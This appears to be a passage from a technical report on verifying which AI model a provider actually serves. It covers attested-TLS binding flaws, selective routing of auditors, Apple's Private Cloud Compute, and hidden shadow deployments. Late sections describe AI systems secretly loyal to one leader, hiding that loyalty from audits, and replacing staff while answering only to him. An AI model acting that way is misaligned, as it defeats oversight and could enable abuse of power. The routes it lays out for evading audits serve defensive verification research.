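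Other projects also responded. A group within the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, declared its reference implementation vulnerable on 17 July and archived it five days later. The draft-fossati-tls-attestation proposal, a proposed standard for attested TLS, was withdrawn on 23 July. Edgeless Systems published an advisory for its product Contrast on 29 July. Privasys, another vendor, responded in September by moving two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake.

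These dates come from *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), the September revision of Sardar's document. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard. The underlying paper has more standing because it passed peer review for the ESORICS 2026 security conference and its models are public.

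The September revision lists Contrast and Meta's system as still vulnerable, and its timeline contains no acknowledgement from Meta. In August, Sardar had classified Meta's design under the client's TLS nonce alone, but the revision cites an updated specification and classifies it under a nonce combined with the server's public key.

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025; third version dated 20 October 2026) presents a system that fits the second description. For each connection request, the TEE creates a new key pair, and the hardware signs a hash of the public key together with a hash of a bundle that contains the client's nonce. The client checks both hashes. Meta still does this during the handshake, so the binding depends on the private key staying inside the TEE. Trail of Bits, which audited the system for Meta, recommends attesting a value derived from the handshake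 and cites a draft for attestation after the handshake as an example.

### How serious is the flaw?

According to the title of the CVE record, relay works "via extracted ephemeral TLS keys", so an attacker must already have a key that should never leave the TEE. This is compatible with the claim by Sardar and his co-authors that attestation during the handshake fails "even without physical access", because a key can leak through software.

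Some designs supply the private key from outside while the service runs, and whoever supplies it can keep a copy. If the operator supplies it, the binding does not prevent substitution. A bug in the measured code can also reveal the key. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system loaded some configuration after the measurement, which could have let an insider run unapproved code inside the TEE while the attestation still verified. That code could have read the key. Meta fixed this before launch.

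Weak random numbers are another possible cause. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw in some AMD processors that could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, though they concede this doesn't show that any attested TLS product was affected. Kolga and Albers (2026) identify the same weakness in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, posted on a Google Cloud forum.

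Vendors object to broader conclusions, such as SC Media's headline, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the researchers broke one way of tying evidence to a connection and that the hardware root of trust is intact. He is an executive at Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the research supports him on this point, since it assumes sound hardware. Extracting keys from the hardware is a separate problem. Users of an affected service still can't rely on attestation to establish which model answered them, because genuine evidence may come from a different machine.

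The severity scores don't settle the dispute. Sardar argues that attested TLS is among the weakest links because CVE-2026-33697 scores 7.5 out of 10, while several attacks on TEE hardware score between 2.5 and 5.9. However, two of the hardware attacks in that comparison have no score. The September revision also cites 14 published records against attestation during the handshake, but three of them describe the same Cocos AI flaw. The highest-scoring record concerns Contrast policies that fail to detect some substituted software images, which would be a problem whether or not attestation took place during the handshake. Another arose because Cocos AI's software could accept evidence with the binding value missing, which would defeat any binding.

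The risk depends largely on how much someone can do with one stolen key. If a service uses the same key for months, a single leak could let an unmeasured machine answer in place of the attested one throughout that time. If the TEE makes a new key for every connection, as Meta's does, a thief has to steal a key for each connection. An operator who can keep stealing keys has probably broken the TEE's isolation altogether, and may be able to alter the model inside it.

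### Attesting after the handshake

The repair that Sardar recommends is to finish the handshake first, when the application keys exist, and then attest. In outline, it has four steps:

1. The client and server complete the handshake, but the client holds back the question.
2. Each side computes a binding value b from the secrets of this connection. TLS already has a function for this, called an exporter.
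3. The client sends a nonce n, and the TEE returns evidence that contains a hash of n and b together.
4. The client computes the same hash from its own b. It sends the question only if the two match and the measurement is an approved one.

If the evidence comes from a different connection, its b differs and the check fails. Stealing the key that signs the handshake no longer helps an attacker, because that key doesn't determine b. The attacker would need the connection's live secrets. The client can also ask for new evidence later on the same connection, which a service needs anyway if it re-attests. This design adds at least one more exchange of messages before the first question.

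Sardar says "we believe" that this reaches level 3, which is a weaker claim than the formal result against the seven earlier bindings. He also argues that attesting both during and after the handshake is more complex than attesting only afterward and adds no security property.

The binding works only if the measured code computes b itself, from a connection that ends inside the TEE. AMD's SEV-SNP hardware, for example, signs whatever value the protected machine supplies. If the code accepted b from a proxy outside the TEE, the evidence would match the proxy's connection, and the proxy could obtain answers from any model. A reviewer therefore has to check both that b is present and where it comes from.

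Even a perfect binding covers only the machine the user connects to. In Meta's system, the user's device connects to a program called the orchestrator, which sends work to other machines that run the models and combines their outputs. The user never sees those machines' attestations. The orchestrator checks them over the same kind of attested connection, so each connection needs its own binding, and the user has to trust the orchestrator's measured code to refuse an unapproved model.

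Channel binding also provides evidence only to the client. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the application keys, so a client could fabricate a record of the conversation, and a regulator has no reason to accept such a record. Convincing a regulator still requires a receipt.

### Giving a secret to the attested machine

Van Lare proposes protecting the connection with key release. Before any user connects, a verifier gives each approved TEE a secret, and a machine without that secret can't complete the connection.

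This moves the binding problem to the delivery of the secret. The verifier has to encrypt the secret to a key that the TEE has attested, or another machine could receive it. If several TEEs share one secret, holding it proves only that a machine belongs to the group, and one leak affects all of them. The most important risk for substitution is that the party releasing the secret can also give it to an unmeasured machine, so the operator should not be that party.

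### Encrypting the question to an attested key

Another fix is to encrypt the question itself instead of relying on the connection. In the inference protocol of *Attestable Audits*, the client encrypts the question to a public key that the TEE has attested, and the private key stays inside the TEE. The message can pass through any number of proxies or load balancers, because a machine without the private key can't read the question and so can't answer it.

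Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) similarly promises that only the user's device and the selected TEEs can decrypt requests. In the later white paper, the attested TLS session can either carry the requests directly or establish a shared secret from which other protocols derive their keys. The weakness in the session's binding also affects request encryption built on it, because a client that sets up the session with the wrong machine will derive its keys with that machine too.

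The answer needs the same protection as the question. If only the question were encrypted, an outside machine couldn't read it but could still send back its own answer. The client should therefore accept an answer only if it carries a valid authentication code made with a key that only the client and the TEE know. Meta encrypts its responses with a key that only the user's device and the selected server hold.

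Even if a client encrypts its question to an attested key, anyone who obtains the private key can decrypt the question, pass it to another model and return a correctly encrypted answer. Creating a new key for each session means a leaked key exposes only one session, and deleting the key afterwards protects old questions from a later leak. The client also has to include a fresh value in each request and check that the answer contains it, or someone could send back an earlier answer that was valid for the same key.

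A client can combine the two repairs. It can attest after the handshake to establish which machine holds the connection, then encrypt each question to a key inside that machine in case a proxy handles the traffic.

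## Can chosen users or queries be sent to another model without their knowledge?

Channel binding protects only users whose software requires it. An operator could send those users and the auditor to the attested machine, and everyone else to a cheaper model under the same name. This practice, called selective routing, leaves no sign on the attested machine itself.

An ordinary request gives the operator its arrival time, an account or access key, a network address that reveals a rough location, and the text of the question. The operator could use these details to serve the audited model M only for requests that come from auditors' accounts, come from the country that requires the audit, arrive during the week of the audit, or look like tests.

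An attestation displayed on a website shows that some machine loaded M. If an auditor checked it over a bound connection, it also shows that the auditor reached that machine. It doesn't show other users which model answers them, because the load balancer handles each of their requests separately and nothing in the attestation refers to those requests.

### The Volkswagen precedent

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The cars used their full emission controls during a test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring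 equipment on board.

The car's software could detect a test from the test conditions, without identifying the tester. AI benchmarks have the same weakness, since many of their questions are public and easy to recognise.

### What AI providers have done

Misrouting can happen by accident. On 5 August 2025, a bug began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for longer inputs. Anthropic, in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, puts the initial share at about 0.8% of requests. A load balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, according to InfoQ (2025). About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so a user's later messages tended to go to the same servers as the first.

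As a result, some users had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other. Two further bugs, which damaged answers in other ways, made the cause harder to find. Anthropic blames infrastructure bugs alone, but a deliberate scheme affecting the same share of users would have produced equally confusing reports.

An auditor could easily have missed the problem at its initial rate. Suppose that 0.8% of traffic goes to the wrong servers and the auditor sends 100 test requests:

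| How the service routes requests | Chance that at least one test goes astray |
|---|---|
| Each request independently | 55% |
| Each session as a whole, with all the tests in one session | 0.8% |
| The operator recognises the auditor and routes the tests correctly | 0% |

The first figure is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰. Even when an auditor's request is misrouted, the auditor has to notice that something is wrong with the answer. If every user's software had checked an attestation that covered the server's configuration, each misrouted request would have caused an error from the first day, unless the approved list also included the long-input configuration.

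Other providers have announced their routing. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) describes DeepSeek's plan to answer every request for V4 Pro with V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, from 14 September 2026. Customers would pay less, but a company that had tested its product on V4 Pro would start getting answers from Flash without changing its code. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen.

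A case closer to Volkswagen's arose in April 2025, when Meta entered one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and released a different version for public download under almost the same name. Meta had called the LMArena version experimental in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised.

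None of these cases involves a provider that secretly routed auditors to one model and customers to another. DeepSeek and OpenAI announced their changes publicly, which distinguishes them from deception, but a user who missed the notice is no better informed. A notice at the moment of use is more likely to reach the person affected. Apple added one for AI features that send data to Google's servers (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*). This popup shows where the data goes, but an auditor would also want each answer to identify the model that produced it.

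### Every client has to check

Selective routing becomes much harder if every user's software checks the attestation for its own connection and sends nothing when the check fails. If the operator then directs a user to an unmeasured machine, the user gets an error instead of an answer. If the software also encrypts the question to a key inside the attested machine, the load balancer can't read the question, so it can't route by content.

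The operator can still choose among machines that pass attestation. During a staged software update, a service has at least two approved measurements, and it may also have approved several models or system prompts. If a new release fixes a fault in the old one, the operator could keep the auditor on the new release and leave chosen users on the old one. A machine with compromised hardware might also pass.

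Users also need to check measurements against the same list of reference values. If the operator can give each user a different list, it can approve a special model for one person. A public log that nobody can alter without detection prevents this if the user's software accepts only measurements from the log.

The simplest way to remove the remaining choice is for clients to accept exactly one measurement. Large services can rarely do this because they update thousands of machines while people are using them. They can instead make users indistinguishable to the system that assigns their requests to machines.

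### Hiding who is asking

Suppose an operator has a machine that passes the attestation check but serves the wrong model. If all requests look alike, the operator can send a particular user's next request to that machine with probability q only by diverting a share q of all requests. For a 90% chance of diverting one user's request, it has to divert 90% of all traffic, including about 90% of the auditor's requests.

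Making requests look alike requires hiding each user's network address, letting users prove, without revealing their identity, that they may use the service, and choosing a machine for each request without knowing who sent it.

A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address from the operator. The user's device encrypts the request and sends it to the relay, which knows the address but can't read the request. The relay forwards the request to the operator, which sees only the relay's address. The usual protocol for this is Oblivious HTTP.

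The operator still needs to know that the user is entitled to the service. An anonymous credential proves this without a name. One kind uses an RSA blind signature, in which the issuer signs a token without seeing it. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d returns the original number, modulo N. The device picks a random token m and a random number r. Then, with all arithmetic modulo N:

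1. The device logs in and sends m·rᵉ to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks the account and returns (m·rᵉ)ᵈ, which equals mᵈ·r.
3. The device divides by r and obtains mᵈ, a valid signature on m.
4. Later, the device sends m and mᵈ through the relay without logging in. The service checks that (mᵈ)ᵉ equals m.

As an example with small numbers, let N = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2. The device sends 7, receives 28 and divides by 2 to get 14. The service later receives 5 and 14, and accepts them because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer saw only 7 and 28. It can't connect them to the token 5, because other tokens combined with other values of r would also produce 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and encode the token before signing it.

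The issuer could defeat this by signing one user's tokens with a key it uses for no one else, which would mark those tokens. Users' software therefore has to check that the issuer signs everyone's tokens with the same key.

### Private Cloud Compute as a worked design

Apple combines all these defences in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which runs models too large for its phones and computers. Apple's original description of the design, *Private Cloud Compute*, requires "non-targetability", which means that an attacker must not be able to target chosen users' data without attempting a broad compromise of the whole system. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) calls this an interesting idea that nobody had applied to machine learning before, and notes that it also limits the damage from hardware that leaks data.

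Apple's purpose is privacy, but non-targetability also obstructs selective routing, because an operator has to recognise a user before it can pick a machine for them. A request proceeds as follows:

1. The device identifies itself to an Apple identity service and receives a long-lived token with a blind signature.
2. Through a third-party relay, it exchanges proof of that token for a batch of one-time tokens, which also have blind signatures.
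3. The load balancer offers the device a small set of machines that are likely to be free. It has no information about who is asking.
4. The device checks the machines' certificates and attestations, and encrypts the request only to those whose measurements appear in a public log.
5. The request goes through the relay with a one-time token attached. A gateway checks that token, and the chosen machine decrypts the request and checks the long-lived token inside it.

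Apple's systems outside the protected machines can read only the one-time token and limited information about the request, such as what they need to select the right model. Apple describes the load balancer's choices as "statistically auditable". Someone who collected the sets of machines offered to many devices could check whether some devices were offered certain machines too often.

Random selection prevents the operator from singling a user out, but the user can still reach a compromised machine by chance. If one machine in 1,000 is compromised and requests are spread evenly, each request has a 0.1% chance of reaching it. A user who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of reaching it at least once.

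### What outside researchers found

For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices. They confirmed that it uses the PCC protocol but found that the tokens did not always work as Apple described.

The finding most relevant to anonymity is that a salt, an extra value stored with each one-time token, can link that token to the long-lived token it came from. Anyone who has the salt and both tokens can therefore tell which requests share a long-lived token. Apple reduces this risk by giving all three only to the machine that processes the request. The load balancer therefore can't use the link to choose a machine, but code on the chosen machine could use it to recognise a returning device.

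The other flaws weaken Apple's control over access more than they weaken anonymity. A one-time token worked for two to five requests. The service accepted tokens from a different Mac, and it didn't verify the signature on the long-lived token. Apple responded by clarifying its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

Dittmar and colleagues also put standard benchmark questions to the PCC model from December 2025 to early March 2026. When they repeated some of the questions, they got the same results, even though Apple had announced a new model in January. These results are direct evidence only about requests from the researchers' own devices. If non-targetability holds, they are also some evidence about other users, because Apple's load balancer couldn't have singled out the researchers' devices. The code on the PCC machines could still have detected that the questions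 were a test, so the evidence also depends on what that code does.

### PCC since its move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* still lists non-targetability as a core requirement. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust, and it records the Google hardware in an append-only ledger.

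Apple also said that the Google version would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview, and it promised an updated security guide later in the year. ConductAtlas's record of the guide shows that the mid-2026 text still includes non-targetability. That confirms the policy but doesn't test the new machines. The experiments by Dittmar and colleagues ended before the extension, so they don't cover those machines either.

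An assurance report from Apple (2026) covers the company's controls over provisioning (preparing machines for PCC) during the year to April 2026. Provisioning affects which machines can receive requests, but it is separate from how the load balancer distributes users' requests among those machines.

PCC also doesn't fully prevent substitution, because Apple approves its own models. The public log lets outsiders identify the code on the machines, and Apple protects the model files against alteration, but neither measure shows that an independent auditor examined the model. Apple may also publish the software up to 90 days after its measurement enters the log, so people may use a release before outsiders can inspect it.

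### How Meta's system compares

Meta's Private Processing has similar protections against targeting. It sends requests through a third-party relay and uses anonymous credentials to confirm that they come from a genuine WhatsApp app.

The main difference for selective routing is that Meta's orchestrator makes a second choice of machine when it passes work to the model machines. The relay and credentials hide the user's identity from the outer load balancer, but the orchestrator needs the request's content to do its job, so it could send certain questions to a different model. Because the orchestrator runs in a TEE, the rule for doing this would have to be in measured code or in configuration that the code accepts. Reviewers therefore have to examine its routing rules as well as its check on each model machine.

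### When the request identifies the user

An encrypted question has to be decrypted for the code that answers it. The text may contain the user's name, employer or address, and a familiar benchmark question may reveal that the user is a tester. If the measured code can direct requests to several models, it can use any of these details to choose the model and still pass attestation. Reviewers can look for a rule that does this, but the search is harder because Apple publishes the PCC software mainly as compiled programs, with source code for only part of the security-critical software.

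Details outside the message can also help an operator single out groups of users. Apple's load balancer needs some information about the request to choose a model. Dittmar and colleagues found that a request on the device specifies the model, adapter, language and feature, among other things. If the language reached the load balancer, the operator could treat speakers of a less common language differently. The relay hides individual addresses, but IronCore Labs, a security company, points out that this doesn't rule out targeting a region.

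The relay protects users only if its operator doesn't share address information with the service. If the two companies compare records, they can match an address to a request by when the request arrived. Users can't verify that the companies keep their records separate, so they have to trust them to do so. Collusion alone isn't enough to substitute a model, because the companies also need a machine that passes the user's check but gives the wrong model's answers.

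### Business customers

A business customer usually identifies itself with every request so that the operator can bill it and apply its contract. The contract may also restrict where the operator processes data. On Apple's developer forum, someone asked in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors* whether apps for business users could rely on such regional limits, and what evidence would show where PCC had processed a request. Meeting these requirements makes customers easier to tell apart. If only one customer in a region has a particular arrangement, even an anonymous credential for that arrangement identifies the customer.

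These customers can give up anonymity and make the check stricter instead. A company that runs its own client software can accept only the measurement its auditor approved, and accept a new measurement only after agreeing to the update. The operator may then know who is asking, but it has no other approved model to send them to. The auditor can also mix test questions with ordinary work sent through the customer's own account, so that the operator can't tell from the account which questions are tests.

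### When the operator writes the client

All these defences depend on software on the user's device, which the operator often supplies. Apple, for example, writes both the PCC service and the operating system that checks it. An update to that system could remove the check or send requests elsewhere. Researchers can't confirm that the device software matches published source code, because Apple doesn't provide full source or reproducible builds. Dittmar and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the compiled programs, and their results apply to the versions they examined.

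The device also decides whether a request goes to PCC. Dittmar and colleagues found that a background program chose between the local model and PCC without telling the user, and that there was no setting to use only local models. In the macOS version they tested, proofreading stayed on the device while summarising used PCC. Users can check afterwards by exporting a report of PCC requests, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually*, but Apple also writes the software that produces the report.

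A check inside an ordinary web page is weaker still, because the browser downloads the page's code from the operator on each visit. The operator could give the auditor a page that verifies the attestation and give a chosen user one that displays a green tick without verifying anything. Client software from an independent developer avoids this. If the operator has to supply the client, it can publish the source, make the builds reproducible and record every release in a public log. Users' devices should then refuse any version that isn't in the log, so the operator can't give one person a special version without leaving a public record.

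## What if a privileged user wants the unaudited model?

A privileged user who wants the unaudited model will ignore or turn off any check on their own device. The operator can serve this user from a shadow deployment while the public service keeps running the audited model M and passing every check.

The privileged user might be the operator's chief executive, a government official or a large customer with a private agreement. The operator deceives the regulator, the auditor and perhaps its own board. All of them need evidence that doesn't depend on the user's cooperation.

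### Why private access is a concern

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or expose it. AI systems that could do their jobs would weaken that check.

A shadow deployment could give a few people what Davidson and his co-authors call exclusive access, meaning much stronger capabilities in strategy, hacking or weapons design than anyone else has. In 2025 many employees of AI companies could use "helpful-only" models, which have few safeguards, and the public got more restricted versions months later. The researchers expect companies to narrow this access as models become more dangerous. But an executive could demand to be exempt and unmonitored, citing productivity or legal liability,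 and a head of state could cite national security. In April 2025 no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

The report also warns of AI that is loyal to particular leaders. Such a system may openly put one person's orders above the institution's rules, and an operator could run that version privately alongside M. It may also hide its loyalty and appear to serve everyone. If M itself has a hidden loyalty that the auditor missed, attestation will correctly confirm that the model being served is M. Only a better audit can fix that, since no model has been substituted.

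These arguments rest on scenarios and on the history of coups, and they concern AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. A shadow deployment would still matter with weaker models. If an audit led a company to add safeguards against helping with fraud or hacking, an executive could use a private version without those safeguards while the company publicly cited the audit.

### Declared tiers and undeclared ones

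Unequal access doesn't necessarily involve substituting one model for another. AI companies openly offer different versions to different customers. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Forethought even recommends giving powerful hacking capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems, under close monitoring, and only later to others.

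Developers also have to run unaudited models to build and test them, so banning them entirely is unworkable. A more practical rule would require the operator to declare every version that answers requests outside testing, say who may use it and for what, and have it audited. Each version would then have its own reference value. A privileged user of a declared and audited version would be getting what the operator says they are getting, even if the audit was shallow.

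The rule has to cover internal use, because an executive's private version of the model would probably run on the company's own machines. Its exemption for testing also needs limits on users, duration and computing power, because otherwise the operator could describe the executive's version as an experiment.

### Why attestation can't prove completeness

Let S be all the machines that the operator could use to run a model, and let A be the machines that it presents for attestation. Let L be the list of declared and audited models. If every check passes, attestation supports this claim:

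For every machine a in A, the model on a is in L.

The regulator wants a stronger claim:

For every machine s in S, the model on s is in L.

The second claim follows from the first only if A contains every machine in S that runs a model. The operator chooses which machines to put in A, and a signature from one machine gives no information about any other. If the operator has 100,000 chips and attests 99,992 of them perfectly, we know no more about the remaining eight than if it had attested none. Better cryptography can't solve this, because it doesn't reveal how many machines there are.

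*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same separation in its plan for checking compliance with rules on large AI projects. One task is to verify that the declared uses of AI chips comply. The other is to verify that there are no undeclared uses, which means accounting for all activity in known data centres and establishing that there are no hidden ones. The paper points out that someone trying to avoid detection would exploit whichever task the verifier does worst. Testing the public product doesn't help with the second task, because it can't reveal a deployment that the public can't reach.

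Chips that can't run anything without approval would make the count easier, because the regulator would have to count only the chips without this lock. Baker and colleagues discuss such hardware, which would block a violation as well as reveal it. Older chips don't have the lock, so the operator might need to replace them.

### Counting the chips

An inventory is the most direct evidence of completeness. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering each high-performance chip when it leaves the factory. A central database would record the chip's serial number, owners, transfers and declared use. Certified third parties would regularly audit the sites that hold the chips.

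For a shadow deployment, the inventory has to be almost exact. Suppose that an operator has 100,000 chips and that the private model fits on eight, the number in a common type of AI server. Eight chips are 0.008% of the fleet. The table shows how many such servers could be missing from inventories of different quality:

| Share of chips accounted for | Chips unaccounted for | Complete eight-chip servers among them |
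|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | 125 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 12 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 1 |
| 99.993% | 7 | 0 |

Accounting for 99.9% of the fleet's chips would still leave enough to run twelve private services for a few people each. A model that needs more chips would be somewhat easier to find, but even one that needs 80 would occupy only 0.08% of the fleet.

Random inspections have the same difficulty. The fleet in this example fills 12,500 servers, so an inspector who examines 125 of them at random has a 1% chance of picking the one that runs the private service. If the inspector draws a new sample every month for a year, the chance rises to about 11%, assuming that the service stays on one server and that a visit would reveal it. The inspector also can't pick a server that isn't on the list.

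These inventories were proposed with larger violations in mind. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sets the goal of verifying that "not many" advanced chips are in use at undeclared locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data centre that keeps a registry of its chips' activities and lets outsiders verify it, to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. This can rule out a secret training run, which needs a great many chip-hours. But a private service on eight chips uses only 5,760 chip-hours in a 30-day month, out of the fleet's 72 million.

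Baker and colleagues limit their plan to workloads that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on small users. They acknowledge that this limit has a drawback, since a frontier model may be dangerous even in a small deployment.

The size of the deployment depends on what the privileged user wants. Forethought's most extreme scenarios involve millions of AI systems working for one person. If one eight-chip server could run 100 copies of a model at once, a million copies would need 80,000 chips, and anyone taking even a poor inventory would notice that most of the fleet was missing. A crude inventory could therefore rule out a secret AI workforce, but it could fail to detect a single AI secretly advising the user.

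### What the chips are computing

Even a perfect list of chips doesn't show what the chips are doing. The operator might declare that a server runs M when it runs something else, or runs both at different times. Attestation can cover the servers that support it. For the rest, researchers have proposed measuring physical quantities such as power draw, because an inspector can place the meter outside the hardware that the operator controls.

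Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation a power meter would fail to exclude. The meter gives the total energy E, which depends on the computation roughly as

E = rC + E₀

where C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation, and E₀ is the energy that goes on everything else, such as cooling. The inspector wants to know C but measures only E. The value of r varies with the number format, the voltage and the data, all of which the operator controls, so the same reading is compatible with many values of C.

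The researchers express the uncertainty as β, the largest hidden computation that the reading can't exclude, divided by the most work the machine could do in its declared number format. On NVIDIA A100 chips, β was 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format than the declared work. The 1.16 figure combines several worst cases that may never occur together, but a schedule they devised still hid at least 0.41 on the same scale. With the strongest extra conditions, including rerunning the declared work under the same operating conditions, β fell to 0.059.

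Even the best of these results is far too coarse to detect a small private service. If β were 0.059 across a fleet of 100,000 similar chips, the meters could miss work equivalent to 5,900 chips, more than 700 times the eight in the example. Meters are more useful on machines that the operator declares idle, because no declared work could explain their energy use.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a more specific method, which compares a chip's electrical current with recordings of the declared workloads and raises an alarm if none match. The check worked when the recordings included every declared workload, and it falsely flagged 0.6% of ordinary text generation. At that rate, checking each chip in the example fleet once would produce about 600 false alarms. Even if the check also caught all eight undeclared chips, only 1.3% of the alarms would be real.

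An alarm also reveals little about its cause, because hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. A retrained copy of M is probably even harder to detect, since it performs almost the same arithmetic as M. The recordings come from the monitored chip while the operator controls its work, so an inspector would have to supervise the recording.

Some restrictions against secret training don't affect a private service. One proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would put chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections couldn't carry the data that chips exchange during training, but they could carry the text of users' conversations, which is all a shadow deployment has to carry.

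### Who holds the keys

A regulator could try to stop the operator from loading the private model instead of looking for it. If the weights exist only in encrypted form, nobody can run them without the key, and several parties can share control of that key. Forethought suggests requiring permission from several people before anyone can use a model without safeguards.

A simple scheme lets any two of three parties recover the key. For example, if the key is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line 7 + 3x, computed modulo 11, has the value 10 at x = 1, 2 at x = 2, and 5 at x = 3. The company, the auditor and the regulator each receive one of these points. Any two points determine the line, and the key is its value at x = 0. A single point is compatible with every possible key, so the company can't decrypt the weights without the auditor or the regulator.

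In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a design for controlling weights after they leave their builder. It is meant for builders whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. The builder signs a set of conditions, and a key broker releases the decryption key only to a machine that meets them, much as the key's owner does in Li and colleagues' design. According to Help Net Security, the machine's attestation also covers a key for receiving secrets, and the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only the attested program can use it.

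This can prevent some shadow deployments. If a bank hosts another company's model, the bank's chief executive can't run the weights in a program that lacks the required safeguards, because the broker won't give that program the key. The builder can also withdraw permission later, but this works only if the machine then deletes its key.

The release is still a developer preview. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, but the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the GPU's cryptographic verification, so a builder has to test the intended hardware separately. The broker also relies on the hardware's signing key staying secret.

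Custody guarantees only that any machine running M meets the builder's conditions, so even a finished version would not restrict a machine that runs another model. The bank's executive could therefore use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that organisations holding such weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable".

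Custody is weakest when the operator built the model. The operator then writes the conditions, controls the key and normally has a readable copy of the weights from training. Its chief executive can approve a second set of conditions for a private version, or use the readable copy without involving the broker. Giving outsiders shares of M's key doesn't help if the operator alone holds the key to a retrained version.

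Joint custody would constrain the model's builder only if it started during training, before anyone at the company had a readable copy. The protected machines would encrypt each new set of weights as they produced it and release the key only with outside approval. Every retrained version would need the same protection, because any retraining run could produce a model without the original safeguards. This would be a heavy burden, since technical staff often retrain models in their research, as Forethought notes.

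This is still one of the few approaches that might work against a very small deployment. Baker and colleagues think that security features in chips could keep a frontier model contained if every copy were encrypted and only chips with those features could decrypt it. Because this method restricts which chips can decrypt the weights, it doesn't matter that eight chips are a tiny share of the fleet. But they say that such features still pose unsolved technical problems, and that people could probably get around them until research has progressed. Their working paper had not gone through formal peer review.

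RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls to protect weights from organised criminals and insiders, and estimates that a company could introduce them within six to twelve months. These controls would make it harder for an employee to copy the weights to an unapproved machine. But an executive who can approve exceptions doesn't need to steal the weights, so the operator would have to give someone else the power to refuse those exceptions. Forethought likewise argues that security has to hold against the most senior insiders.

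Forethought also recommends recording a model's hash right after training and keeping copies of the hash in several safe places. Anyone who later compares the hashes can tell whether somebody has altered M. The comparison can't reveal a separate private model, because using one leaves M unchanged.

### Logs and insiders

Logs would show who used which model and for what, if every use passed through the logging system. A tamper-proof log protects the entries already in it, but the operator can leave the shadow deployment out from the start, so the log, like the attestations, can be accurate but incomplete.

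The remedy is to log a step that the private service can't avoid. If the weights are under joint custody, the outside key holders can record every release of a key, so nobody can load the model without creating an entry. Otherwise, records from other organisations, such as the supplier's delivery records or the electricity company's bills, can contradict the operator's account, but they are rarely precise enough to reveal eight chips.

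People may notice an unaudited model even if it doesn't appear in the records, because somebody has to install the server, copy the weights and keep the service running. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and nearly ready to use, since they need no new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the model and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n people. This is 92% for 50 people and 23% for five.

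The real chance that someone in a small group talks is probably lower, because the executive can choose people who are unlikely to. Interviews by inspectors could help, but how much depends on how well the people involved can lie. Baker and colleagues expect all methods that rely on personnel to be unreliable for small deployments. Automation could weaken these methods further by reducing the number of people involved. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a government AI project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

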